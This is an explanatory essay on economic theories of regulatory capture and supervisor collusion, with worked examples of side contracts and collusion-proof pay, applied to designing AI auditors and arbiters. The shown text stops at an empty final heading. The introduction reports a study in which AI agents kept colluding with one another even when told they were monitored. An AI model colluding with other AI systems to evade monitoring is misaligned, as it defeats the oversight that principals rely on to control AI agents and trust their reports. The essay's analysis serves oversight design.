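# Regulatory Capture and Supervisor Collusion: Economic Theories and the Design of AI Arbiters

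## What a supervisor does and how it can be turned

Regulatory capture occurs when a body that oversees an industry drifts towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. Supervisor collusion is a secret agreement between a supervisor and the party they watch, at the expense of whoever hired the supervisor. Economists have two main accounts of how these things happen. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. From 1986 Jean Tirole, later with Jean-Jacques Laffont, treated the problem as a hidden deal that the right pay and rules can make unprofitable. Dal Bó's 2006 survey, *Regulatory Capture*, starts from Stigler's approach and then uses a three-level model in the style of Laffont and Tirole to examine what happens inside the regulator. The hidden-deal account applies to factories and audits as well as to ministries.

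The question now applies to AI systems both as supervised parties and as supervisors. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found in experiments that telling AI agents they were being monitored generally reduced their collusion with one another only marginally. People who rule on disputes have also begun to rely on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for relying on AI too much.

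### Three parties

A workshop owner cannot watch every worker all day, so the owner hires a foreman. A legislature wants an electricity utility to charge fair prices but has nobody to examine the utility's costs, so it sets up an agency to do so. Investors who want to know whether a firm's accounts are true rely on an auditor.

Each case has the same three roles. The principal is the party on whose behalf someone enforces the rules, here the owner, the legislature (or the public behind it) or the investors. The supervisor observes another party and reports or rules on it. The agent is the party under supervision, here the worker, the utility or the firm. Regulators, inspectors and auditors are all supervisors, and so is an arbiter, which decides whether the parties kept an agreement and what follows if they did not. Tirole (1985) lists nine such trios in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the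 working paper behind the 1986 model, including a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, and the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a student.

A principal uses a supervisor to learn what it cannot observe itself. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) treat the US Congress as the principal, a regulated monopoly as the agent and a regulatory agency as the supervisor. They assume that the agency has the time, resources and expertise to learn about the firm's technology and that Congress does not. Congress sets the policy but depends on the agency for the facts. They quote the legal scholars Breyer and Stewart, who observed that Congress usually gets only an agency's official view of its own activities, which may omit unfavourable information.

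This dependence leaves the principal vulnerable, because a supervisor's report can differ from what it saw, and the principal receives only the report. Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) argues that officials can be captured because they have discretion, and that they have discretion because they know more than the politicians or voters they answer to.

If nobody could secretly reward the supervisor, the gap would hardly matter, because the principal could pay a fixed wage whatever the report and the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. Both Tirole's 1985 paper and the later one with Laffont start from this case. But under a fixed wage the supervisor also loses nothing by lying, so even a small favour from the agent can be enough to make the supervisor lie. Tirole's 1985 paper draws some of its evidence from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting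 agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers when management asked what went on in the shops. A foreman who covered for the workers got a calmer shop in return. Tirole offers this evidence as casual, and two French organisations are a narrow base for a general claim, but they show that the reward need not be money.

### A buyer, a contractor and an inspector

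A numerical example helps explain the remaining terms. A buyer regularly hires a contractor for jobs, half of them easy and half hard. The contractor knows which are which, but the buyer can't tell from the finished work. Suppose a hard job costs the contractor 300, including a normal profit, and an easy one costs 200. The buyer needs every job done, and the contractor would refuse hard jobs at 200, so the buyer pays 300 by default. If someone shows that a job was easy, the buyer pays 200 for it.

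When a job is easy and nobody has revealed that, the contractor collects 100 more than the work requires. This is an information rent, the extra payment an agent earns because the principal cannot see its circumstances. With no inspector, the rent averages 0.5 × 100 = 50 per job. The monopoly in Laffont and Tirole's model earns its rent in much the same way. A firm with efficient technology can pretend to be inefficient, reach the same costs with less effort, and collect the compensation meant for a firm that had to work harder.

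Now the buyer sends an inspector. When a job is easy, the inspector finds proof of it with probability 0.6 and otherwise finds nothing. When a job is hard, there is no proof to find.

| Job | What the inspector finds | Share of all jobs | Price if the inspector always reports | Price if the inspector stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Nothing | 0.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Easy | Nothing | 0.2 | 300 | 300 |
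| Easy | Proof that the job was easy | 0.3 | 200 | 300 |

An inspector who always reports honestly lowers the average price from 300 to 270, a saving of 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 per job before the inspector's pay. Even an honest inspector is therefore not worth hiring for more than 30 per job. An inspector who never missed an easy job would save 50. The other 20 is lost on easy jobs where the search finds nothing (0.5 × 0.4 × 100).

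The buyer's entire gain from inspection comes from the bottom row of the table, which covers three jobs in ten. Those are also the only jobs on which the contractor has any reason to approach the inspector after the inspection.

### What the contractor can buy

The agent's stake is what it gains if the supervisor stays silent or rules in its favor, and the agent would pay up to that amount. In the bottom row the stake is 100, the difference between the two prices. In the other rows it is zero, because the contractor gets 300 whatever the inspector does. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole's firm earns no rent under any report if its technology is inefficient, so it has no reason to pay the agency.

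Suppose the inspector has found proof, and the contractor offers favours that cost the contractor 40 in return for a report that the search found nothing. If the inspector accepts, the two have a side contract, a hidden agreement on what the supervisor conceals and what it gets in return. The contractor receives 300 instead of 200, spends 40, and gains 60, while the buyer pays 100 more.

The 40 that the contractor spends on favours is worth less than 40 to the inspector, because most people value hospitality less than the same sum in cash, and cash carries a risk of prosecution. The transfer rate, *k*, is the value to the supervisor of each unit that the agent spends on influencing it, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the example *k* is 0.5, so favours that cost 40 are worth 20 to the inspector, and if the contractor spent its whole stake of 100, the inspector would gain only 50.

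Laffont and Tirole express the same idea from the firm's side. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency the equivalent of one dollar, where λ (lambda) measures the waste. So *k* = 1/(1 + λ), and a *k* of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1. In their account, λ covers the inefficiency of the transfer, including legal risk and the official's own attachment to public service. It also covers the cost of organising to make the transfer, which is probably small for a single firm and may be large for thousands of scattered consumers. The figure of 0.5 is only illustrative, and the right one for a real supervisor depends on the law, the profession and how closely the supervisor is watched.

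If the inspector accepts such an offer every time, the average price goes back to 300. The buyer loses the saving of 30 and still has to pay the inspector's wage.

The supervisor and agent can also make a deal before the inspection. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish this case, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look, from the standard one, in which the two agree to misreport what the supervisor found. Before the inspection, a contractor with an easy job faces a 0.6 chance of exposure, so it would pay at most 0.6 × 100 = 60 for the inspector not to look. Once the proof exists, it would pay up to 100. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore advance deals if inspection takes little effort and is likely to produce information. If inspection is laborious, the inspector has another reason to accept the deal,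 because it also saves work.

What the inspector can conceal or invent depends on the kind of information involved. The inspector in the example holds hard information, which is evidence that a supervisor can hide but cannot forge, such as dated delivery notes or a soil test from an outside laboratory. Laffont and Tirole also give their agency hard information. If the agency has learned the truth about the firm, it can reveal it or claim to have found nothing. If it has learned nothing, it can only say so.

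Soft information is a report that nobody else can verify, so the supervisor can claim anything. Tirole's 1985 illustration comes close to this: a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can falsify the evidence to understate how many there were. Soft information also makes extortion possible. If the price depended only on the inspector's word, the inspector could threaten to call a hard job easy unless the contractor paid, and a contractor whose job really was hard might well pay to avoid a loss of 100. With hard information the threat fails, because the inspector has no proof that the job is easy. Anyone judging a real supervisor should therefore ask early on whether its findings rest on evidence that a third party could examine.

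### Collusion and capture

The deal between the contractor and the inspector is collusion, which in supervision means a hidden agreement between supervisor and agent at the principal's expense. In competition law, the word usually refers to rivals fixing prices. Capture is a lasting bias in a supervisor or its rules towards the interests of those it oversees, with or without a hidden agreement.

Collusion and capture can each occur without the other. An inspector who takes one payment on one job and reports honestly from then on has colluded, but it would be odd to call the whole inspectorate captured. An agency that recruits most of its staff from the industry, takes its data from the industry and hears little from anyone else may come to interpret every doubtful case as the industry would, even though nobody has made a deal. Some scholars, including Carpenter and Moss in *Preventing Regulatory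 Capture* (2014), would call this capture only if the industry had intended the bias and acted to bring it about.

Published work does not keep "capture" and "collusion" distinct, which can mislead readers. Laffont and Tirole subtitle their paper a theory of regulatory capture, though it models side contracts. Dal Bó's survey of capture covers revolving doors (officials moving into industry jobs, and the reverse), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure on regulators. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), a theoretical paper on how colleagues should check one another's work, assumes that they do not collude and then briefly considers what would change if they did. If they could talk but not pay each other, small contract changes might be enough, such as a penalty for evaluations that match the evaluated person's own information too closely. Side payments would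 be more serious, since an agent could bribe her evaluator to protect her own pay.

The distinction matters to a designer because a side contract needs two willing parties and a price, and the principal can try to push that price beyond what the agent will pay. A tilt may have no price. Suppose that the buyer's inspectors, after years on the contractor's sites, come to share its view that most jobs are harder than they look. They receive no favours, but they search less closely, and on easy jobs they now find proof with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The buyer's saving falls from 30 to 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 per job. The only visible sign is fewer reports of easy work, which the buyer would also see if the jobs had become harder.

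## Who gains from controlling a supervisor

Anyone who designs a supervisor should first list the parties who would want to control it and estimate what control is worth to each. In the example above, the contractor would want to control the inspector. Suppose the buyer is a city that orders 1,000 jobs a year. The inspector finds proof of an easy job on about 300 of them, so an inspector who always stays silent is worth about 30,000 a year to the contractor. A rival firm that wants the city's business may also be interested, since it would gain from an inspector who is hard on the incumbent. The city's taxpayers bear the loss, but if there are 100,000 of them, each loses 0.30 a year, and hardly anyone will read inspection reports to save that amount.

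### Regulation as a good

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, built a general theory on imbalances of this kind. He held that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and he treated regulation as a good with a demand and a supply. Industries demand it because only the state can coerce. Politicians supply it because they need votes and money. In return, an industry provides campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and, he conjectured, business for legislators' law firms.

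Stigler listed four things that an industry might want from the state. One is cash, such as the $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies that US airlines had received by 1968. Another is control over the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes and promote complements, so butter producers would like it to discourage margarine and encourage bread. Finally, they want the state to fix prices, because firms that agree on a price themselves are each tempted to undercut it.

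Stigler thought cash was usually not the best of the four, even though it appears to be. The United States limited oil imports by quota, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as well. He reasoned that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered refining. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, doubted this because the government could have limited the cash to companies already in business on a given date.

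The industry does not get everything a private cartel would choose. Politicians care about the number of firms as well as their size, so small firms do better than they would in a market. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedure also costs money, and outsiders get a say. Stigler's example is railways that had to keep unprofitable lines open.

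### Why small groups beat large ones

Voters choose rarely, and they choose between whole packages of policies. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined enemies of them all, while the many people who would have paid for those favours barely notice. Stigler concluded that the political system tends to carry out the strong preferences of minorities and ignore the weak preferences of majorities.

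Even well-informed taxpayers may fail to organise. Suppose that a campaign costing 10,000 would make the city's inspector honest again and save the taxpayers 30,000. Each would have to give 0.10 to get back 0.30. But a taxpayer who gives nothing still gets the 0.30 if the campaign succeeds, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) centres on this free-rider problem. The contractor doesn't face it because it is a single firm. Sam Peltzman, who was Stigler's doctoral student and later his colleague, writes in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, that Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact producer groups organise more successfully than consumers.

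Peltzman saw something like this in 1970–71, when he sat on a US government committee considering whether to let railways and truckers compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the change, while neither the railways nor the shippers, who would have paid less, actively lobbied for it. The proposal died after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most House members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Ford became president in 1974 and asked for a deregulation bill himself, and within about five years Congress had passed every item on the committee's agenda. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. Peltzman adds that the lobby of truckers and their union, which had looked fearsome in 1971, had essentially disintegrated.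 A well-organised group can therefore lose its influence when circumstances change.

Posner concluded that the economic theory of regulation did not say what size of group is most likely to succeed. An industry of 10 firms that each give $1,000 raises $10,000, but an industry of 10,000 firms needs only $1 from each to match it. Large groups also have more votes, and they need the state's help more because they can hardly run a private cartel. Farmers, barbers and trade unions have all won protection. For someone listing the interested parties, group size is therefore a useful first guess at who will act, but it can't replace checking who has organised.

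### Stigler's two tests

By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Farmers who owned trucks wanted loose ones, and the public had an interest in protecting roads from heavy trucks. Stigler used one measure for each interest and estimated how a state's weight limit in 1932–33 varied with each measure, holding the other two fixed.

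| Difference between states | Limit for four-wheel trucks | *t*-value | Limit for six-wheel trucks | *t*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +3,360 lb | 4.0 | +4,370 lb | 2.0 |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | +2,870 lb | 2.8 | +7,880 lb | 3.0 |
| 10 percentage points more high-quality highway | +2,640 lb | 3.0 | +2,530 lb | 1.2 |
| Share of variation explained | 50% | | 24% | |

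The *t*-value compares an estimate with its margin of error, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more. Stigler reported that all three measures were significant and had effects in the expected direction. This holds for four-wheel trucks, but the road-quality result is weak for six-wheel trucks. The four-wheel equation fits some states closely. For New Jersey, which had many farm trucks, short rail hauls and good roads, it predicts a limit of about 30,100 pounds, and the actual limit was 30,000.

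The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offered a rival explanation for the rail-haul result, as Carrigan and Coglianese report in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls because goods travel further to reach people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. The payload limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain away. Both states allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway, although serving a second station does not make a truck wear out the road faster.

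Stigler's other test concerned occupational licences, which keep out newcomers. For eleven occupations, he asked whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was a larger share of the workforce and where more of its members lived in big cities, which makes organising easier. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Together, the two measures explained a third of the variation for veterinarians but less than 1% for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in big cities clearly mattered, but share of the workforce did not.

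He also compared professions in 1960. Members of licensed professions had an average income of $8,741, against $5,768 for the unlicensed, and were much less likely to work for a business with a reason to oppose licensing. Higher incomes could be a result of licensing as well as a cause, but Stigler assumed that the gap had existed before licensing. He called the regression results "not robust" and claimed only "a modicum" of further support from the comparison.

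### Peltzman's vote-seeking regulator

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, modeled Stigler's argument and found that it did not imply complete victory for the industry. Stigler had in effect described an auction with many bidders and one winner. Peltzman's regulator wants the largest possible majority, so it considers the votes it loses as well as those it wins.

In the first version of the model, the majority is

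*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of voters and *n* the number who benefit. The net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is *f*, and the net probability that a loser opposes it is *h*. Support grows with each beneficiary's gain, but more and more slowly. Opposition grows faster and faster with the burden on each loser. When people seldom notice what a policy does to them, the regulator does best to concentrate the gains on a few and spread the losses over many, which is Stigler's result. But the regulator also stops short of the burden that would raise the most money for the winners. Near that maximum, a slightly heavier burden brings in almost nothing and still angers the people who bear it.

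Peltzman then applied this to an industry whose price the regulator sets. The majority now depends on the price *p*, which consumers dislike, and on the industry's profit π, which producers reward. The best price satisfies

∂*M*/∂π = −(∂*M*/∂*p*) ÷ (*d*π/*dp*)

The left side is the number of votes that one more dollar of profit brings in. The right side is the number of votes won by cutting the price just enough to cost the industry one dollar. If the right side were larger, the regulator would gain votes by cutting the price, and if it were smaller, by raising it.

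Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a tiny cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. The regulator will therefore always set the price below the monopoly level if consumers react at all. By the same reasoning, it will set the price above the competitive level if producers reward extra profit. Capture is partial because moving the price all the way to either side's preferred level would lose the regulator more votes than it gained.

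Suppose, for example, that each unit costs 20 to make and that consumers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*. Suppose also that the industry's support, in thousands of votes, is four times the square root of its profit, and that consumer opposition is three times the price.

| Price | Profit | Support | Opposition | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competitive) | 0 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| 36 (regulator's choice) | 1,024 | 128 | 108 | 20 |
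| 40 | 1,200 | 139 | 120 | 19 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 160 | 180 | −20 |

The industry ends up with 64% of the monopoly profit. If consumer opposition fell by half because fewer people noticed the price, the regulator would choose a price of about 46 and the industry would get about 88%. The industry would get the full monopoly profit only if opposition vanished. The table also illustrates why Peltzman expected politicians to regulate natural monopolies and highly competitive industries before those in between. A regulator that moves the price to 36 gains 80 if the price starts at 20 and 40 if it starts at 60, but only about 1 if it starts at 40.

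Peltzman pointed out an important gap in the model, which shows that the outcome lies between the two extremes but not where. An industry that got 99% of the monopoly profit would satisfy the equation as well as one that got 5%, so evidence that consumers get something doesn't show that capture is mild. He also simplified by assuming that the regulator answers directly to voters, though legislators or a president usually appoint it. For an auditor or an arbiter, something else would have to replace the "majority", such as future clients or reappointment. The logic should carry over if both sides can affect that replacement.

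### From capture to harm

Economists associated with Chicago often argued not only that industries shape regulation but also that regulation usually does more harm than good. Stigler argued that an industry gains less from a grant of state power than everyone else loses. Posner wrote that some fifteen years of research had found no tendency for regulation to appear where markets fail. The strongest evidence came later, from deregulation. Susan Dudley, writing in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, puts the efficiency gains from freeing trucking, railways, airlines and telecommunications at the equivalent of 7–9% of GDP, with most of the gains going to consumers.

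That evidence concerns rules on prices and entry, which restrict competition by design, so we can infer much less from it about inspection and auditing. The inference also ignores what would happen without a supervisor. The inspectors at the end of the previous section had come to see things the contractor's way, but they still saved the buyer 15 per job, so the buyer should keep them if they cost less than that. Andrei Shleifer, in the same collection, makes a similar argument from history. He argues that markets and courts failed to deal with many problems, including dirty air and water, and that regulation was more often than not an efficient response. He adds that ignorance, ideology and narrow goals explain many bad rules that people blame on capture.

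There was little evidence for the theory. Posner, who was sympathetic to it, knew of only three studies that had tested it rather than the looser idea that interest groups matter. He thought only the truck study clearly supported the theory. Researchers had picked industries that looked captured at first glance. Few had looked at industries that sought protection and failed, or at the new rules on car safety, pollution and lending, which no industry had obviously wanted. Posner called the theory so "spongy" that almost any observation could fit it.

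Other critics objected that Stigler treated the regulator as a black box that turns industry pressure into policy. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials they appoint, although the two face different incentives. Laffont and Tirole's three-party model later described what happens inside the regulator. Coglianese's essay for The Regulatory Review, *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, objects that Stigler also treated "the industry" as a single unit, when firms in one industry often want opposite things.

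Stigler later advised researchers to deduce a policy's true purpose from its effects. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Carpenter objects that a neutral regulator can also favour large, old firms. It has more data on them, so it is less uncertain about their products and can reasonably approve them sooner. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this account fitted the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on drugs far better than Stigler's did. If he is right, someone judging a supervisor cannot infer capture solely from a pattern of decisions that favours established firms.

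In a 2022 retrospective quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman credits Stigler with asking the right question and calls Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". He argues that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, though, the industry usually has a prominent part in what it does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is harsher and, as Conversable Economist reports, says that Stigler's "as a rule" claim is false. Peltzman's version seems more useful to a designer because it is consistent with Sunstein's counterexamples, most of which concern where rules came from.

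### Applying the step to AI companies

Companies in the same industry can sincerely want opposite things from the state. In the introduction to their collection, Lancieri and Zingales mention that Facebook has asked for regulation and that Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental rules to raise its rivals' costs. AI developers are likely to split in the same way, and a worked example shows how this can happen even if they care equally about safety.

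Suppose a law would make every AI developer pay for an outside safety audit costing $10 million a year. One large developer has revenue of $10 billion, and five small ones have $30 million each. The audit would take a third of each small developer's revenue, and all five would probably close. If the large developer picked up half of their $150 million in sales and kept 40% of that as profit, it would gain $30 million and pay $10 million. It should favour the law, and the small developers should fight it. Now suppose the law exempts any developer with revenue below $500 million. The large developer would still pay $10 million but gain no customers, so it should oppose the law, while the small ones would no longer have a reason to.

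The large developer may have a much bigger stake in the auditor than in the law. If an unfavorable audit delayed a model with $2 billion in annual revenue by three months, the developer would lose $200 million in profit at the same 40% margin, ten times what it stood to gain from the first version of the law. A company can therefore campaign openly for audits and still have a strong interest in a lenient auditor.

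The versions of the theory make different predictions about such a law:

| Version | Who wants the law | What the auditor does later |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler (1971) | Established developers, as a barrier to new rivals | Serves established developers |
| Peltzman (1976) | Whichever side offers politicians more support | Settles between developers and the public, and moves if one side stops paying attention |
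| Peltzman after fifty years | Often other groups, against the developers' resistance | Gives developers a prominent say |
| Carpenter | No particular prediction | May pass established developers sooner, with or without their influence |

Posner's doubts apply here too. A handful of rich developers could organise easily, but they would have fewer votes to offer than farmers do. He noted that the car industry, with few firms and many workers, still failed to stop safety and emission rules. He also drew on Stigler's argument for why firms in the same industry might each pay for lobbying instead of free-riding. If the form of a rule affects them differently, each wants a say when politicians choose the form, and the exemption in the example is a choice of this kind.

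Total spending by AI companies on lobbying and elections is a poor guide to who is likely to control an auditor, because it combines money spent for and against the same clause, and some of it may concern chips, copyright or taxes. A designer would learn more by sorting the spending by company and clause, then comparing each company's position on the law with its position on who appoints the auditor, who pays it and who sees its report.

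## Modelling the deal between supervisor and agent

Whether a deal happens depends on who would pay to control the supervisor and how much, and on what the principal pays the supervisor for each possible report. Tirole's 1986 article on collusion in organisations works out which payments a principal should choose if it expects the supervisor and the agent to make any secret agreement that benefits them both.

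### Four states of nature

An owner (the principal) employs a worker (the agent) and a supervisor. Only the worker produces anything. The profit before wages is

*x* = θ + *e*

where *e* is the worker's effort and θ (theta) is productivity, which may be low or high for reasons outside anyone's control, such as the condition of the machines. The worker knows both. The owner sees only *x*, so a good year might mean that the worker tried hard or that the machines ran well. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence of θ and sometimes finds nothing. The worker knows which of these has happened. All three sign their contracts before anyone learns θ, and the worker and the supervisor both dislike risk.

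This gives four possible situations, which economists call states of nature. Suppose (in thousands of dollars) that θ is 150 or 160 with equal probability and that the supervisor finds proof 60% of the time in either case. Effort of *e* costs the worker *e*²/40, so an effort of 20 costs 10. Beyond 20, an extra unit of effort costs the worker more than it adds to profit. The worker could earn 100 elsewhere and the supervisor 50. The table shows the best contract for the owner if hidden deals are impossible, assuming that the worker's utility is the logarithm of the wage less the cost of effort.

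| State | Productivity | Supervisor's evidence | Probability | Effort | Profit before wages | Worker's wage | Wage less cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Proof | 0.3 | 20.0 | 170.0 | 110.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | Low | None | 0.2 | 19.6 | 169.6 | 106.1 | 96.4 |
| 3 | High | None | 0.2 | 20.0 | 180.0 | 113.8 | 103.8 |
| 4 | High | Proof | 0.3 | 20.0 | 180.0 | 110.0 | 100.0 |

The supervisor gets a wage of 50 in every state, so lying gains them nothing when nobody can offer favours. Because the wage carries no risk, the owner need not pay more than the supervisor could earn elsewhere.

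When there is proof, the owner knows how productive the worker was and can pay the same net amount, 100.0, whether productivity was high or low. Without proof, a productive worker could pretend to be unproductive, produce 169.6 with an effort of only 9.6, which costs 2.3, and collect 106.1, leaving 103.8. The owner must therefore leave a productive worker at least 103.8 for producing 180. To make pretending less attractive, the owner also asks for slightly less effort when productivity is low and nobody can prove it.

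The worker gets more than 100 in one state and less in another, and on average gets just enough over 100 to make up for the risk. In the earlier example, the contractor knew which jobs were easy before taking them, so its information rent was a real gain. Tirole's worker signs before knowing the state, so the owner can take the expected rent back in advance through lower pay in other states.

### Where the flat wage fails

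Suppose now that the supervisor and the worker can make a side contract, and that productivity is high and the supervisor can prove it. If the supervisor shows the proof, the worker is left with 100.0. If the supervisor hides it, the owner sees a profit of 180 and an empty report, mistakes this for state 3, and pays 113.8 instead of 110.0. The worker is then left with 103.8, a gain of 3.8. The supervisor earns 50 either way, so any favour of value will persuade it to hide the proof. If the worker passes on half the gain, each is 1.9 better off at the owner's expense. Tirole's 1986 model assumes that none of the favour's value is lost in the transfer (a transfer rate *k* of 1), which is the worst case for the owner.

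To prevent deals, the owner must choose payments so that, in every state, the supervisor and the worker together do at least as well by being honest as by acting as if they were in any other state. Tirole called these conditions coalition incentive constraints. In the table below, *S* is the supervisor's wage, *W* is the worker's wage, *g*(*e*) is the cost of effort, subscripts give the state number, and Δ is the gap between high and low productivity (10 in the example).

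| True state | What the pair could do instead | Condition that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| High productivity, proof | Hide the proof | *S*₄ + *W*₄ − *g*(*e*₄) ≥ *S*₃ + *W*₃ − *g*(*e*₃) |
| High productivity, no proof | Cut effort by more than Δ and pass for unproductive | *S*₃ + *W*₃ − *g*(*e*₃) ≥ *S*₂ + *W*₂ − *g*(*e*₂ − Δ) |
| Low productivity, proof | Hide the proof | *S*₁ + *W*₁ − *g*(*e*₁) ≥ *S*₂ + *W*₂ − *g*(*e*₂) |

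Only the sum matters, because the supervisor and agent can divide it between themselves as they like. With the flat wage, the top condition fails because it requires 150.0 to be at least 153.8. The middle condition holds with 153.8 on both sides, and the bottom one holds because 150.0 is greater than 146.4.

The worker must also have no reason to pretend to be unproductive without the supervisor's help. This condition is the same as the middle one, but without the supervisor's wage, and it applies whether or not hidden deals are possible.

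### How the owner should respond

The owner can close the gap of 3.8 by paying the supervisor more for proof of high productivity, by paying the worker more when the proof comes out, or by paying either of them less when it does not. The best contract uses all of these, because spreading the adjustment puts less risk on any one person. In Tirole's 1986 solution, the supervisor's wages rank

*S*₄ > *S*₁ > *S*₂ = *S*₃

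The supervisor earns most for reporting the evidence that the worker most wants to hide from the owner. The supervisor earns least for an empty report, and this wage is the same whether profit is high or low, because otherwise the pair could choose whichever profit level brought the higher wage. The worker's net pay still depends on luck, and unlike before, it is higher with proof of high productivity than with proof of low productivity.

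The owner doesn't need to pay the supervisor a special reward for proof of low productivity. In the example, this proof raises the worker's net pay from 96.4 to 100.0, so the worker wants the owner to see it, and a supervisor on a flat wage has no reason to withhold it. Tirole concluded that the supervisor is by nature an advocate for the agent. Left to itself, it will report evidence that excuses the agent and withhold the rest. A finding in the agent's favour, however well documented, is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor is independent.

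Suppose the owner keeps the flat wage, knowing that the worker will hand over 1.9 whenever there is proof to hide. In state 4, the owner then pays 163.8 in wages, and after the side payment the supervisor has 51.9 and the worker 101.9. The owner could instead offer, for proof of high productivity, 51.9 to the supervisor and a wage of 111.9 to the worker. Both would end up where the side contract would have left them, without hiding anything, and the owner would still pay 163.8. The owner can replace any contract that tolerates a hidden deal with an honest one in this way, so it loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, under which no side contract leaves both supervisor and agent better off. If the side payment is worth less to the supervisor than to the worker, the honest contract costs the owner less. With *k* at 0.5, the worker's 1.9 is worth only 0.95 to the supervisor,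 so the owner can match the deal for 0.95 less.

This strong result depends on the principal knowing whom it is dealing with. Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, describes work by Kofman and Lawarrée in which only some auditors are honest and the principal can't tell which. A reward large enough to stop the dishonest auditors from colluding also goes to the honest ones, who would have reported anyway. If few auditors are dishonest, tolerating some collusion may be cheaper than paying everyone. According to Açıkgöz, Tirole also considered the case for eliminating all collusion extreme, because some side favours sustain long working relationships that the organisation needs.

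### How much depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk

Paying the supervisor more for one report than for another doesn't have to raise the average wage, but it makes the wage uncertain, and a supervisor who dislikes uncertainty will ask for compensation. In Tirole's 1986 model, the whole cost of preventing collusion comes from the risk that the supervisor and the worker bear when pay is designed to encourage honest reports.

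A supervisor who is indifferent to risk can buy the enterprise. In the example, profit after paying the worker averages about 65.0. If the supervisor pays the owner a fixed 15.0 and keeps the rest, it earns 50 on average, as before, though its income now varies from about 45 to 55. It has no reason to hide proof of high productivity, because it would have to pay the worker the extra 3.8 itself. The supervisor and the worker now have an ordinary owner-worker relationship, and the threat of collusion costs the original owner nothing.

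Few real supervisors could take this offer. An inspector would need enough savings to absorb a bad year, and Tirole notes in the 1985 paper that the sale works only if the observed outcome captures everything the principal cares about. A factory's profit might do that, but a regulator cannot buy the public's benefit from clean water, because the regulator receives no money from it.

At the other extreme is a supervisor who judges a job by the lowest wage it could pay. A bonus for proof would not persuade such a supervisor to accept a lower wage in the other states, so it would only add to the owner's costs. The owner does better to give that money to the worker, who values it, by paying the worker the same whether or not there is proof of high productivity. The proof then affects nobody's pay, and the supervisor never reports bad news about the worker, though it still reports good excuses.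 Most people fall between the two cases, and the more a supervisor dislikes risk, the less evidence against the worker the owner will find worth paying for.

The 1985 paper's example of a production engineer who checks a worker's pieces for faults gives a starker result. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the owner pays the engineer, who then pays the worker, a penalty for reported faults only gives them a reason to report fewer and share the savings. Tirole found that the engineer's information then becomes worthless, so the owner would not hire an engineer at all. Another measure of quality, even a rough one such as customers' returns, would change this, because the owner could tie the engineer's pay to it.

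Two later papers reach more optimistic conclusions. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra when the supervisor checks the worker's effort instead of productivity and the evidence is hard. This is probably because a worker can choose effort but not luck. If the contract makes shirking unprofitable, nobody shirks, and the owner never has to pay the large reward it promised the supervisor for catching a shirker. In Tirole's model, productivity is high half the time whatever anyone does, and the owner pays the supervisor each time it finds proof of this. This gives the designer of a supervisor a reason to have it check what the agent did rather than the agent's circumstances, where there is a choice.

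Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, found that an owner does better to hire a supervisor than to monitor the worker personally, even if the owner could monitor equally well and the supervisor might collude. According to Açıkgöz, one advantage is that an owner who had to pay a bonus for high output would never admit to seeing it. The worker would expect this and stop trying. A supervisor who is paid for reporting high output makes the promise of a bonus credible.

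### Why there may be no bribes to find

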